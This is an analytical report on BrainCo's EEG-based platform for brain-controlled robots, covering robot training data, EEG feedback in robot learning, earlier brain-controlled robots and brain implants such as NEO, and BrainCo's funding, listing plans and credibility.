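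Zhang Zhengtao, chairman of the robot-hand company 中科慧思, told *Science and Technology Daily* (2026) that a lack of data is why no mature model can yet control a hand with 20 to 30 degrees of freedom well. Revo 3 falls in that range. Zhang's company and BrainCo both develop data-collection equipment, so they have a commercial reason to stress the shortage.

A robot can learn one narrow task from a few dozen examples. In *Tri-Manual Visuomotor Imitation Learning of Robot Policies* (2026), a three-armed robot learned to hang up a towel from 47 demonstrations. It succeeded in 17 of 25 attempts, or 19 with the paper's own training method. But a robot for ordinary homes would need much more varied data, because it would have to handle different fabrics, hangers and rooms.

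The three sources in BrainCo's system have different strengths:

| Source | Cost | Realism | Transfer to a robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating a robot | High | Real objects and contact forces | Direct for the same robot, weaker for others |
| Recording people | Lower | Real objects and natural movement | Software must adapt the movement to a different hand |
| Simulation | Very low per attempt | Approximate, especially for cloth | Usually needs some real demonstrations as well |

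Robot data is expensive partly because the hardware wears out. *Science and Technology Daily* reports that an advanced touch-sensing hand costs well over 100,000 yuan and lasts under three months in continuous industrial use.

People are easier to record in large numbers. *Zeva-Ego* (2026) describes EgoVerse, a dataset with 1,362 hours of demonstrations by 2,087 people. Another dataset, Egocentric-10K, contains about 10,000 hours of first-person video from factory workers, according to *RxBrain* (2026). Video shows where a hand goes but not how hard it presses, which is the main reason to add a touch-sensing glove.

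Even crude simulation can help train robots. *Improving Imitation Learning Efficiency for Manipulation through Geometric Prior Pretraining* (2026) tested simulated scenes containing only a flat surface, an object and a cube in place of the hand. Software generated the movements. On many of the tasks tested, robots first trained on these scenes did better early on than robots without that training, when both had only a few demonstrations of the task itself. The results suggest that the benefit carries over to real robots, but they still need the demonstrations.

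### Recording someone folding a towel

Suppose an operator wearing RevoHuman takes 20 seconds to fold a towel. A camera records the towel, the glove records finger movements, and touch sensors register when the fingers pinch the cloth.

Software must first align these streams on a single timeline. If the touch data lags the video by a tenth of a second while the hand moves at 30 centimetres a second, the pinch will appear three centimetres from where it happened. 财经网's *灵巧智能WRC 2026* (2026) describes a competing recorder that takes 120 colour images a second and keeps its streams within 50 microseconds of each other. BrainCo's launch texts give no such figure.

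The software then translates the movement of a human hand into one the robot's hand can make, often by matching the positions of the fingertips. Next, it cuts the recording into examples. Each pairs what the sensors showed at a given moment, oₜ, with what the hand did next, aₜ. At 30 examples a second, the towel provides 600. A simple form of training adjusts the model π to make its total error as small as possible:

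L = Σₜ ‖π(oₜ) − aₜ‖²

Here π(oₜ) is the movement the model predicts. If the operator's hand moved two centimetres left and the model predicted one centimetre left, the error in that direction is one centimetre. After training on enough varied examples, the model should be able to predict a sensible next movement for a towel it has never seen.

EEG could be another input alongside the images. *Brain-Language-Action (BLA) Models* (2026) describes such a model. An encoder converts a stretch of EEG into the numerical form that a language model uses for words. The language model processes this with a written instruction and outputs the robot's next action. The same brain signal can therefore lead to different actions under different instructions, unlike in a fixed control mapping, which ties each decoded label to one command.

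This design requires somebody to wear a headset whenever the robot works, so a robot folding towels by itself in a laundry would have no EEG signal to use.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HumanCOIN*, suggest an approach that could avoid this problem. They treat intent as a hidden state, z, between what people see, o, and what they do, a:

p(a | o) = ∫ p(a | o, z) p(z | o) dz

The chance of a particular action is an average over everything the person might intend. If the operator could be about to fold the towel or shake it out, an ordinary model has to learn both possibilities from the same image. EEG provides a partial, noisy trace of the intent, m. One model could learn to predict m from what the person sees, and another could learn to predict the action from m and what the person sees.

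A robot could then work without a headset by using its own prediction of m. But that prediction would contain only information already in the images. Any benefit would have to come from EEG helping the model learn better during training, and only an experiment can show whether it does.

### What EEG could add

EEG can show a slow change in voltage, called the readiness potential, that builds up over hundreds of milliseconds before a voluntary movement. Like the P300, it is small and usually has to be averaged over many repetitions, so it would be difficult to find in a single towel fold.

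Early warning of a movement is also less useful in a recording than in live control, where a prosthetic hand could use the extra time to react. Software training on a finished recording can use the data from half a second later, which shows where the hand went.

Other sensors can also detect intention. Wu and colleagues point out that people look at an object before they reach for it and their forearm muscles tense in advance to suit its expected weight. 雷峰网 reports that ORIGINFLOW, a company at the Beijing conference, makes a wristband that reads muscle signals about 50 milliseconds before movement. *Continuous Conditioning of VLAs with Augmenting EMG and Visual Task Descriptors* (2026) describes a robot model that takes muscle signals directly as input. Muscle signals appear later than the readiness potential but are much stronger.

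EEG may be more useful for marking mistakes. If the operator drops a corner of the towel and picks it up again, a model that copies everything will learn the drop too. Within a fraction of a second of noticing a mistake, the brain produces a response called an error-related potential. Software could use this signal to find and remove the faulty part of the recording. The camera would show the dropped corner anyway, so EEG would help most with errors that are hard to see, such as a grip that felt insecure but held.

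EEG could also provide a rough measure of attention, and BrainCo could conceivably adapt its attention trainers to flag recordings made by tired operators. But a bored operator may still fold a towel perfectly, so checking the finished towel would be a more direct test of the demonstration.

### Using the brain's error response as a reward

Some researchers have used error-related potentials in reinforcement learning, in which a robot tries different actions and learns to repeat those that earn a high score, called a reward. A robot that earns a reward only for completing the task may learn very little, because at first it almost never succeeds. An observer's brain signals could in principle provide feedback along the way, without the observer pressing a button.

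*Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Kim, Shin and Lee, 2025) tested this with a simulated arm that had to move a can past four obstacles. For each stretch of EEG, a decoder estimated the probability, p, that the observer had seen an error. The robot's reward combined 1 − p with rewards for success and penalties for collisions. The decoder was right about 70% to 90% of the time for most people.

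Late in training, the arm succeeded in 39% of attempts with EEG feedback. It never succeeded with very sparse feedback, which consisted only of rewards for success and penalties for collisions. It succeeded in 54% of attempts with a carefully designed reward that also favored staying close to an ideal path.

A follow-up on a similar task by Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, changed the formula so that a probable error produced a penalty:

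r = r_task + α(0.5 − p)

The weight α sets how much the EEG affects the reward. If p is 0.8 and α is 0.3, the robot loses 0.09 points. Under the earlier formula, the same probable mistake would have earned a positive reward of 0.2 before weighting.

Without EEG, the arm succeeded 22% of the time. With EEG, it succeeded 33% of the time at a weight of 0.1, 30% at 0.2 and 37% at 0.3, but only 26% at 0.4 and 14% at 0.5, apparently because too much noisy feedback made it overcautious. Results varied widely, with standard deviations of 38 percentage points without EEG and 45 at a weight of 0.3, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The earlier experiment worked best at its highest weight, 0.7, which suggests that the best weight depends heavily on the task and the reward formula.

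Both experiments reused EEG from 12 people who had watched a different, physical robot for a study published in 2019. No one watched the simulated arm. Neither paper explains how the researchers matched recordings to the simulated arm's movements. If they chose recordings from "error" trials whenever the simulator detected a mistake, the useful information came from the simulator, and the EEG only added noise.

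Neither paper reports a control test with shuffled EEG. The experiments are reasonable evidence that a robot can learn from feedback as unreliable as decoded EEG, but weak evidence that it can learn from a live observer's brain signals.

### Is it worth wearing the cap?

A camera and a glove already record the action that the robot has to copy. EEG can help only if it adds information they miss, and towel folding is a poor task for recording EEG because the operator moves both arms and looks around constantly. A model might use the EEG mainly to detect those movements, which the other sensors measure more accurately.

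Seated recordings are cleaner but less natural. *HumanCOIN* cites *EgoBrain* (2025), which paired a 32-channel EEG headset with first-person video. The dataset contains 61 hours of recordings from 40 people performing 29 scripted everyday actions while seated.

*HumanCOIN* itself is much larger and closer to what BrainCo's English release describes. It contains 12,500 hours of people handling objects, but only 500 of them include EEG. Another 2,000 hours include muscle signals without EEG, and the remaining 10,000 rely on video, from which software estimates where the person was looking. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to the higher cost of collecting EEG and muscle signals. An EEG cap also slows down every session, which is a serious drawback for a company trying to gather as much varied data as possible. The recordings also raise questions about consent and ownership.

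BrainCo has published no result showing that EEG improves a robot's performance. It could test this by training three models on the same towel-folding demonstrations: one without EEG, one with the operators' EEG and one with EEG shuffled between demonstrations. If the model with the correct EEG folded more new towels successfully than both others, the signal would be adding useful information. BrainCo would also need to compare it with a model trained without EEG on the extra demonstrations it could buy with the money spent on EEG caps.

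Outside researchers may provide some evidence on the rest of the system. In June, BrainCo announced a scholar programme that offers $3,000 to $20,000 for published papers using the Revo 3 hand (*强脑科技全球学者计划正式启动*, 2026). Researchers can exchange the reward for BrainCo products. The announcement does not mention EEG. It also does not require favourable results, but readers of the papers should know about the payments.

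## Earlier brain-controlled robots and brain implants

People had controlled robots with EEG for many years before the Shanghai demonstration. BrainCo's claim that its platform is a "world's first" could still be true of something narrower, such as the range of robots it supports or the way it combines every step in one graphical product.

### What would have to be new?

In 2008 Christian Bell and colleagues at the University of Washington reported that nine people had used EEG to tell a humanoid robot which object to pick up and where to carry it, a job similar to the one BrainCo's arm did 18 years later. Their system used the P300 paradigm and identified the user's choice among four options in five seconds with 95% accuracy, or about 20 bits a minute.

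eWeek describes BrainCo's claim as being to the first integrated system for controlling robots with signals from an EEG headset. In that form it is wrong, unless "integrated" has a very narrow meaning, because the 2008 system also ran all the way from the scalp to the robot.

Support for several robots is not new either. Standard messaging software, such as the free Robot Operating System, can pass a decoder's label to any robot that has a program to receive it. BrainCo may have written more of these receiving programs than anyone else, which would save researchers a lot of time, but the launch texts don't list the robots' makes or models, so outsiders cannot count the programs.

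The remaining, narrower claim in the Chinese announcement on 千龙网 is that the platform is the first integrated, graphical, one-stop system for developing brain-controlled robots. Knowing how researchers developed such robots without one helps in judging this claim.

### Cerebot and its separate programs

Researchers in Tianjin built a system called Cerebot, which lets a person steer NAO, a small humanoid robot, by looking at one of four flickering pictures. They had to combine the EEG recorder's software, a signal-processing package called OpenViBE, the robot maker's programming tool, and programs they wrote in MATLAB and C++. One computer displayed the pictures and another processed the EEG.

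Setting up a session required a tape measure, a cap and a syringe of gel. A new user then completed 32 training trials of about nine seconds each, just under five minutes in all. Afterwards, a researcher analysed the recordings in MATLAB and chose by hand the frequency at which each picture produced the strongest response. For the picture that flickered at 12 Hz, this could be 24 Hz, because the response was sometimes stronger at twice the flicker rate than at the rate itself. The researcher also set a threshold for each frequency, halfway between its average power when the user looked at the matching picture and when they looked at another.

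The researcher entered these settings in OpenViBE. During live control, the software examined the latest three seconds of EEG every half second and issued a command when one of the four frequencies passed its threshold. A separate C++ program translated the command and sent it to the robot over Wi-Fi. Someone also had to start the robot, enter its network address and open another program to show the user the robot's camera view.

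The published results come from one man. His tasks were to make the robot walk past obstacles to a light switch, follow exit signs towards a staircase, and fetch a balloon. In the second task, the fourth picture made the robot stop if it was walking and say "excuse me" if it was standing still, so four pictures could trigger five behaviours.

BrainCo's platform would remove much of this work if it performs as the company describes. A researcher would not have to write the C++ program or move settings from one piece of software to another. The cap would still need fitting, and many users would still have to record some EEG for calibration.

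### Packages that already joined some steps

Other developers had already combined several of BrainCo's five steps. BCI2000, a research package from the early 2000s, combined recording, signal processing and the user's task in one system. OpenViBE, which the French research institute Inria released in 2009, lets researchers build an experiment by connecting boxes on a screen. It can record EEG, run a paradigm, train a decoder and send its labels to another program. Also in 2009, Emotiv began selling a consumer headset with software that let users train a few mental commands and link them to keystrokes.

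All three packages therefore cover most or all of acquisition, paradigm and decoding. BrainCo adds ready-made connections to other companies' robots and a built-in way to map labels to robot commands. The narrow Chinese claim is plausible, since none of the three came with that combination as a standard product for humanoids, arms and robot dogs. But BrainCo's announcement does not compare the platform with any earlier package, and a laboratory or small company could easily have built something similar without attracting attention.

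Being first in this sense is a modest achievement. It would make the platform a more convenient research tool but does not affect how accurately the platform reads brain signals.

### A page-turning humanoid and a robot dog

Other Chinese groups had shown brain-controlled robots in public shortly before BrainCo did. X-Humanoid, a robotics centre in Beijing, unveiled a full-size humanoid called TienKung 3.0 in February 2026. RoboHorizon's *Mind-Controlled Humanoid Robot Turns Pages, No Brain Surgery Required* describes a video in which an operator wearing a headset makes the robot turn the pages of a book.

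Turning a page is difficult for a robot hand because paper is thin and bends, but it requires very little decoding. One command, "turn", would be enough, and the robot could do the rest from a programmed routine. The article doesn't give the interface's accuracy, delay, paradigm or number of commands, so the video is evidence that the robot can turn a page but only weak evidence about the brain interface. The Yansi Brain game in Shanghai, by contrast, came with an explanation of its flickering lights.

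More than 200 teams took part in a robot competition in Beijing in August 2025. Pandaily's *Brain-Computer Interface Steals Spotlight at 2025 World Robot Championship in Beijing* (2025), which relies on the state broadcaster CCTV, reports that a team from Xi'an Jiaotong University had a robot dog respond "precisely" to brain signals, and that a Tsinghua University team used brain signals to fly a drone past obstacles. Avoiding obstacles takes several well-timed commands, so the drone was probably a harder test of decoding than the page-turning. Pandaily gives no measurements for either machine, so "precisely" could mean that the dog obeyed nine commands out of ten or that it walked smoothly after a single command.

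These demonstrations weaken any claim that BrainCo was the first to control a humanoid or a robot dog with EEG. But they are no better documented than BrainCo's, so they cannot show which group has the best decoder.

### Moving the electrodes closer

Surgeons can place electrodes beneath the skull to avoid its blurring effect. The least invasive position is epidural, on top of the dura, the tough membrane that surrounds the brain. Subdural electrodes lie under that membrane, on the brain's surface. Intracortical electrodes go into the cortex itself. The American company Synchron instead puts electrodes in a blood vessel next to the brain, so the surgeon does not have to open the skull.

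A neuron's voltage fades so quickly as it spreads that a single neuron's brief spike is detectable only within a fraction of a millimetre, so only an electrode in the cortex can record it. *A high-performance brain–computer interface for finger decoding and quadcopter game control* describes a 69-year-old man with two arrays of these electrodes in the part of his brain that controls the hand. Each array has 96 electrodes, 1.5 mm long. Even neighbouring electrodes can pick up signals from different neurons.

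Epidural electrodes usually cannot isolate single neurons, but they pick up faster rhythms than EEG does. The developers of NEO, a Chinese epidural implant, compared the two in their first patient. When he imagined grasping, his scalp EEG showed no significant change above about 40 Hz, while the implant recorded useful activity at more than 200 Hz. These fast signals come from smaller patches of cortex, so they reveal more about how a person intends to move a particular body part.

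The developers also tested how well each kind of signal revealed when he was trying to grasp. They used the F1 score, which combines precision (P), the share of detected grasps that were real, with recall (R), the share of real grasps that the decoder detected:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If a decoder reports 100 grasps, of which 90 are real, and misses another 10, then 90% of its reports are correct and it detects 90% of the real grasps, so its F1 score is 0.9. The implant scored 0.90 and EEG scored 0.16, compared with 0.09 and 0.07 by chance. This is unusually direct evidence because both were tested on the same person and task. But it comes from one patient, and the developers designed their decoder for the implant's signals, so a decoder built for EEG might have narrowed the gap.

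Implants are still affected by some sources of noise. When the patient chewed, a decoder based on common spatial patterns, a standard method for EEG, had a false activation rate of 100%. The developers' own decoder reduced the rate to 20%.

### What surgery costs

Brain surgery carries risks of infection and other complications. Scientific American's *China just approved its first brain implant for commercial use* adds that implants can move, and that scar tissue can build up around them and weaken the signal. Epidural electrodes reduce some of these risks because they do not pierce the brain or its membrane. But the surgeon still has to open the skull, and a person who no longer finds the device useful cannot simply take it off.

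Access to NEO is also limited. Paradromics' *China's Recent Developments and What They Mean for the U.S* puts the total cost of getting the implant at 300,000 to 500,000 yuan and says China's government health insurance does not yet cover it. Paradromics makes a competing implant, so it has an interest in playing down NEO, but NEO certainly costs far more than an EEG headset.

Implants give a better signal but require surgery, which is easier to justify for someone who cannot use their hands than for a healthy engineer who wants to test a robot arm. An implant is therefore not a realistic alternative for most of BrainCo's intended customers.

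EEG also dominates clinical research in China. Chen, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Translation of Brain-Computer Interface in China*, counted 134 registered trials, of which 106 used non-invasive systems. Most of these were for stroke rehabilitation, often using imagined movement to trigger a robotic brace or electrical muscle stimulation. They cite an analysis of eight randomised trials with 235 participants in which such training improved arm function, although they rate the certainty of the evidence as low to moderate. A missed command matters much less in rehabilitation, where the patient may lose one repetition of an exercise, than it does for someone who relies on a robot to drink.

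### NEO and its trials

NEO is the most advanced Chinese implant for restoring movement. A team led by Hong Bo at Tsinghua University developed it with the Shanghai company Neuracle. It has a coin-sized unit set into the skull and eight electrodes on the dura. The implant has no battery and draws power wirelessly from a coil on the patient's scalp. A computer decodes the signals and drives an air-powered glove. The glove closes when the patient imagines grasping and opens when they stop.

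This requires only one command. The patient has to move their own arm to the object, which is why China's regulator approved NEO only for people who have kept some arm function. Patients must also be 18 to 60 years old and unable to grasp because of a spinal injury in the neck. According to China Daily's *Shanghai's invasive BMI medical device gets nod* (2026), the operation takes just over an hour, and patients can usually use the system at home by themselves a month later.

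The approval, on 13 March 2026, followed a study with four people and a larger trial, begun in May 2025, with 32 people at 11 hospitals. To enter the larger trial, patients had to score no more than one point on either grasping a ball or pouring water, according to the registration details on Veeva. Both tasks are part of the Action Research Arm Test (ARAT), in which an examiner scores each task from zero to three. One of the trial's two main outcomes was the share of patients whose grasping responded at three months with the interface on, according to Syfrah (2025), another site that republishes trial registrations.

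Pandaily's *100% Success Rate* (2025) reports that all 32 participants met the main goals and that their grasping scores rose by an average of eight or nine points out of a possible 18. There were no device-related adverse events. The article wrongly attaches BrainCo's name to Neuracle, the company behind the implant, so readers could credit BrainCo with Neuracle's results.

The "100%" is the share of patients who improved and does not measure how often their grasps succeeded. Gong (2026) notes in *World's First BCI Device Registration Approved* that patients improved to "varying degrees". A patient whose glove closed correctly three times out of four could count as a success.

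Whether a patient was wearing the glove during the test also matters. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Correction*, amended a report about a patient with an eight-channel implant whose grasping score rose from 2 before surgery to 18, the maximum, at the three-month follow-up. The original report didn't mention that the interface was working during the later tests, so a reader could have concluded that the patient's hand had recovered completely, when a machine had been helping.

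Some NEO patients seem to have recovered movement of their own. Pandaily reports an average gain of 10.71 points in overall arm function without the interface. All 32 patients received the implant, so the trial had no untreated group for comparison. Months of intensive hand exercises might have produced part of that gain without surgery.

The follow-up was also fairly short. By December 2025 the 32 patients had lived with their implants for a combined 4,951 days, an average of about five months each. Paradromics describes 18 months of follow-up, but the larger trial started only ten months before the approval, so at most the first four patients could have been followed for that long. Five months is enough to detect most surgical complications but not to show whether the signal will last for decades.

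### What "above 90%" measured

China Daily's *Policy, venture capital powering commercial rollouts* (2026) reports a decoding accuracy above 90% and a delay of "mere milliseconds" as results from the 11 hospitals. Chen and colleagues, however, link the 90% figure to the first patient, a man who had lost the use of his hands in a car accident more than ten years earlier. MIT Technology Review's *China has approved the world’s first invasive brain-computer chip* (2026) reports that only one of the first four patients had been described in a preprint, a paper released before peer review.

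After ten minutes of calibration, the decoder could tell with 94% accuracy whether this patient was imagining a grasp or resting. The chance level was high, at 77%, probably because he spent most of the test resting. If so, a decoder that always output "rest" would be right about three-quarters of the time without ever closing the glove.

The F1 score is more informative here because it excludes correct identifications of rest. It was 0.8 after the first calibration, passed 0.9 after three months and averaged 0.91 over nine months of home use. He could also do more with his hand. In one test, he had ten seconds to move an object from the middle of a grid to a surrounding square. He succeeded every time with the interface and 35% of the time without it.

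On average, the decoder recognized the grasp 1.23 seconds after the instruction appeared on the screen, a delay that includes the patient's reaction time. The figure of a few milliseconds may refer to one step in the electronics, just as BrainCo's 200 milliseconds may refer only to processing.

Pandaily calls NEO the first epidural implant with fully wireless transmission, but *Decoding ECoG signal into 3D hand translation using deep learning* (2021) cites a 2019 report of a paralysed man controlling an exoskeleton through a wireless epidural implant. Neuracle has a much stronger claim to the first market approval, which Chen and colleagues support for implants that do not enter brain tissue.

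### Robot arms controlled through implants

Brain implants have given people much finer control of robot arms than opening and closing a glove. In 2012 Jennifer Collinger and colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh reported on a paralysed woman with two 96-electrode arrays in her cortex. After 13 weeks of training, she could control a robot arm's position, wrist angle and grip at the same time, a total of seven dimensions. She succeeded in 91.6% of reaching tasks, compared with about 6% by chance. She steered the movement itself, which people cannot yet do reliably with EEG.

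Electrodes on the brain's surface can also provide continuous control. *Brain-computer interface*, a review for doctors, describes a patient who had 32 of these electrodes for 28 days and used them to move a cursor and a prosthetic arm. The success rates for the cursor were 87% in two dimensions and 80% in three. Moving a physical arm is harder because it has weight and can knock things over.

In China, a team at Zhejiang University implanted an array in a paralysed patient in 2019, and the patient used a robot arm to drink. According to Chen and colleagues, the work had progressed by 2025 to writing Chinese characters with the arm. Other Chinese teams have concentrated on controlling cursors and wheelchairs. One patient with an implant from the company NeuroXess was steering a wheelchair by the fifth day after surgery.

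Neuralink is testing robot arms in CONVOY, which its registration describes as an early feasibility study with three participants, who join by invitation. Paradromics says they come from Neuralink's main trial, in which people control a computer. Scientific American reports that Neuralink's trial had 21 participants in total as of January 2026.

Most public information about the arm comes from videos and interviews. Basenor's *Neuralink Shows Patients Controlling Robotic Arms With Thoughts* describes a video Neuralink posted on 24 April 2026. Health Exec's *Neuralink users reveal power to move robotic arms, play video games*, published when 12 people had implants, says the results had not yet been fully disclosed. None of these accounts gives a success rate or describes how much the robot does by itself.

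Alex, a participant interviewed in Barrow Neurological Institute's *Barrow Patient Begins to Reclaim Independence With Neuralink Robotic Arm*, recalls that the arm worked "10 times better" after the team spent a night improving the robot's software and some of its hardware. His implant had not changed. His account suggests that better robot software can make a brain interface feel much more capable, even when the electrodes are inside the brain.

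### Comparing the figures

| System | Sensor | Users | Task | Commands | Reported performance | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrainCo, 2026 | EEG | One demonstrator | Arm grasps a cup or apple | Not stated | None | Company statement and press |
| University of Washington, 2008 | EEG | 9 | Humanoid fetches objects | 4 | 95% accuracy, 5 seconds per choice | Paper |
| Cerebot | EEG | 1 | Humanoid walks, presses a switch, fetches a balloon | 4 | Control demonstrated in one user | Paper |
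| Carnegie Mellon, 2025 | EEG | 21 with earlier training | Robot hand bends a finger | 2 | 80.56% accuracy | Paper |
| TienKung 3.0 | Non-invasive headset | One operator | Humanoid turns pages | Not stated | None | Video |
| Xi'an Jiaotong robot dog, 2025 | Not specified | Not stated | Dog responds to commands | Not stated | None | Press report |
| NEO, first patient | 8 epidural electrodes | 1 | Glove grasps objects | 1, plus rest | 94% accuracy at first, average F1 of 0.91 | Preprint |
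| NEO, main trial | 8 epidural electrodes | 32 | Glove grasps objects | 1, plus rest | All met the main goals | Trial results reported in the press |
| Pittsburgh, 2012 | 192 electrodes in the cortex | 1 | Arm reaches and grasps | Continuous, 7 dimensions | 91.6% of tasks | Paper |
| Zhejiang University, from 2019 | Electrodes in the cortex | 1 | Arm helps with drinking and writing | Continuous, 3 dimensions | None in the review | Investigator-led trial |
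| Neuralink CONVOY | Electrodes in the cortex | 3 planned | Arm moves objects | Not stated | None | Feasibility study, videos and interviews |

The percentages in this table measure different things. Accuracy is a share of the decoder's choices, Pittsburgh's 91.6% is a share of completed reaches, and the result of NEO's main trial is a share of patients. The robot's contribution also varies. In the UCLA and augmented-reality studies, for example, the robot's software handled much of the grasping, but the woman in Pittsburgh controlled the arm's movement and its hand.

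Even accuracies are hard to compare. One way to allow for guessing is to calculate how far a decoder gets from chance to perfection:

(accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

By this measure, NEO's 94% becomes 0.74, Carnegie Mellon's two-finger result becomes 0.61, and the 2008 humanoid scores 0.93. The humanoid's users picked from a menu of flashing options, which produces a strong response at a known time, while NEO had to judge continuously whether the patient was imagining a grasp. The scores therefore don't show that an EEG cap from 2008 reads the brain better than an implant, and EEG from the same patient did very badly at NEO's task.

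The choice of users also matters. Carnegie Mellon excluded people who performed poorly in early sessions, and NEO's trial admitted only people with a particular injury, whereas BrainCo's user was a healthy employee.

Information transfer rates would make some of these comparisons fairer. DecenTrialz's *Clinical Trial to Evaluate the Safety and Efficacy* describes another NEO study that measures accuracy and bit rate 3, 6 and 12 months after surgery, and the hours patients use the device each month. The study plans to enroll nine people, according to Veeva. The hours may be the most useful measurement, because patients will probably stop wearing a glove that often fails to close.

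## BrainCo's business and the brain data it collects

In January 2026, six months before the Shanghai conference, BrainCo reportedly applied to list its shares on the Hong Kong stock exchange, so it had good reason to want a striking demonstration. It had been selling devices that record EEG for about a decade, including to schools and sports teams. Critics dispute its account of what happens to the recordings.

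### From Massachusetts to Hangzhou

Han Bicheng, a Chinese student at Harvard, founded BrainCo in 2015. The next year the company joined a 12-week programme at the Harvard Innovation Labs, which support student start-ups. Its first headquarters were in nearby Somerville, Massachusetts. The fullest account of these years is *BrainCo* (2025), a hostile but detailed investigation by the American news outlet Hunterbrook.

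BrainCo received Chinese investment in 2017, when the investment office of a co-founder of the internet company Tencent and the state-owned China Electronics Corporation (CEC) led a $15 million funding round. About a year later, officials from Hangzhou visited Somerville and offered BrainCo space for a headquarters. Han later said the visit persuaded him to move. Hunterbrook's reporters went to the Somerville office three times and found it mostly empty. BrainCo has also opened an Asia-Pacific headquarters and research centre in Hong Kong, according to The Standard's *BrainCo sets up Asia Pacific HQ at Hong Kong Cyberport*.

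BrainCo still promotes its connection to Harvard, and its website calls it the first Chinese team to enter the university's Innovation Labs. Harvard told Hunterbrook that it had found BrainCo breaking the university's rules on the use of the Harvard name in 2019 and 2020. The website also called BrainCo's founder "Dr. Han", although he never finished his doctorate. BrainCo corrected this after Hunterbrook asked about it.

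The company's first products were EEG headbands, including Focus EDU for classrooms and FocusCalm, a $279.99 model for adults who want to concentrate or relax. It then added prosthetic hands and legs, and in 2024 it began selling robotic hands to humanoid robot makers such as Unitree. A former executive told Hunterbrook that BrainCo tended to start projects and quickly drop them for the next one. If that is still true, it could be a risk for laboratories considering the new platform for research that will take years.

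By the end of March 2026, BrainCo had served more than 150,000 users in over 35 countries and regions, and almost 30% of its 2025 revenue came from abroad, according to company figures in KrASIA's *After Unitree, BrainCo and DeepSeek are next to test the valuation ceiling*. The article also puts the bionic hand at "a production scale of 100,000 units". This is probably manufacturing capacity, because if BrainCo had sold that many, prosthetic hands would account for most of its users.

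### Why the bionic hand proves little about the platform

The bionic hand is BrainCo's most convincing product. *Chinese neurotech company helps users regain hand function* (Wang, 2026) describes one employee writing calligraphy with it and another playing a keyboard. Wang says users control the fingers "through their thoughts", but the hand mainly relies on muscle signals.

When someone who has lost a hand tries to bend a finger, the brain still sends a command through the spinal cord to the muscles that remain in the forearm. Each nerve cell that reaches a muscle can set off hundreds of muscle fibres at once, so the muscle amplifies the nerve signal. The voltage on the skin can reach several thousand microvolts, compared with 10 to 100 for EEG. The brain has also by then turned the intention into separate instructions for separate muscles, and electrodes at different places on the arm can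 pick up some of these separately.

A person playing the piano with the hand is good evidence that BrainCo can build electrodes, classify muscle signals and control mechanical fingers, and some of that skill is useful for robots. But the hard part of the platform is reading a choice from EEG, and the piano playing is weak evidence that the company can do that. A muscle-controlled hand is also little use to somebody whose spinal injury stops commands from reaching the arm, while EEG might still work for them.

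Han himself has blurred the distinction between muscle control and brain-computer interfaces. In a 2019 interview quoted by Hunterbrook, he said "it's the same technology" and that BrainCo recorded brain and muscle signals together. Recording both in a laboratory would not mean that the prosthesis needs both.

Regulators have not endorsed the platform either. KrASIA reports that the US Food and Drug Administration cleared the bionic hand in 2022, but that decision concerned the prosthesis rather than the platform. *China's BrainCo bets brain tech is a headband, not surgery* (Constantin, 2026) describes the decision as an approval, which is normally a stricter process than clearance.

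### Two billion yuan and a confidential filing

BrainCo confirmed that it had raised about 2 billion yuan ($280 million) from private investors, according to China Daily's *Hard-tech firms spearhead new IPO listing wave* (2026). The venture capital firms IDG Capital and Walden International led the round, and two electronics suppliers, Lens Technology and Will Semiconductor, joined it. The newspaper ranks the round as the second-largest for a BCI company, after Neuralink's. BrainCo said it would use the money to develop its technology and for large-scale production, and gave prosthetics and rehabilitation devices as examples.

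The round came during a boom in funding for Chinese BCI companies. Fu (2026) reports in the *China Securities Journal* article *脑机接口迎产业化落地窗口期* that these companies raised more than 5 billion yuan in 24 deals in 2025, up from 200 million yuan in 2024.

The evidence for the share sale is weaker. China Daily's *‘Hangzhou Six Tigers’ tech startup BrainCo said to file for Hong Kong* (2026), an agency report published on 12 January, cites unnamed people who said that BrainCo had filed confidentially for a Hong Kong listing, was working with the banks CICC and UBS, and could raise several hundred million dollars. BrainCo declined to comment. The Standard and TechNode also reported the filing, but they summarised the same Bloomberg story and so don't independently confirm it.

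He and Wu (2026) reported in *博睿康火速披露招股书*, for the news agency Cailian Press, that by mid-June BrainCo had published neither a prospectus nor a date for its hearing with the exchange. In late August, KrASIA still attributed news of the filing only to market reports. He and Wu put the typical wait in Hong Kong at five to six months, so BrainCo had taken longer than most applicants by 19 August, when Unitree, another Hangzhou start-up, listed in Shanghai. The delay could have many causes, including BrainCo's own choice of timing.

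Because the filing is confidential, outsiders cannot see audited figures for BrainCo's revenue, losses or sales of each product. Neuracle's are public because it published a prospectus in June for a Shanghai listing. It had revenue of 108 million yuan in 2025 and lost 230 million yuan. Like Pandaily, some machine-translated articles from the Chinese business site 36Kr mistakenly call Neuracle "BrainCo", but these figures are not BrainCo's. The implant that surgeons first used commercially on 13 July, according to China Economic Net's *China's BCI Tech Steps Out of the Lab* (2026), is not BrainCo's either.

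### What a good demonstration is worth

BrainCo probably won't earn much from selling research software to laboratories compared with what it has raised, but the demonstration could still be very valuable to the company.

Bloomberg put BrainCo's valuation at $1.3 billion in 2025, according to Hunterbrook. Grand View Research, cited by KrASIA, estimates that BCI companies could realistically sell about $398 million of non-invasive products in 2025, growing by 8.73% a year until 2033. At that rate, the market would reach roughly $780 million in 2033. Even capturing all of it would be a modest business for a company worth $1.3 billion before its latest round, so investors are presumably hoping for something bigger.

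Robots could provide it. Unitree's market value rose from about 61 billion yuan to as much as 357.5 billion on the company's first morning of trading. BrainCo already sells hands to robot makers, and KrASIA suggests BrainCo's brain interfaces could become "an input layer for machines". Investors may struggle to judge that idea from a technical paper, but they can grasp it in seconds by watching a robotic arm pick up a cup for someone wearing a headset.

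BrainCo therefore had a financial reason to show a successful grasp and little reason to publish an error rate, though none of this suggests that it faked anything.

### The government's plans

The Chinese government also wants to develop Han's industry. In July 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and six other departments issued a plan for BCIs. The Language Log blog post *Bioneural Frankenstein* reproduces a summary of the *People's Daily* report on the plan. By 2027 China wants to make electrodes, chips and complete products of international quality, set technical standards and establish two or three industrial clusters. By 2030 it wants two or three companies with global influence, supported by many smaller specialist companies. The plan covers factories and consumer products as well as medicine, so a platform for controlling robots fits it well.

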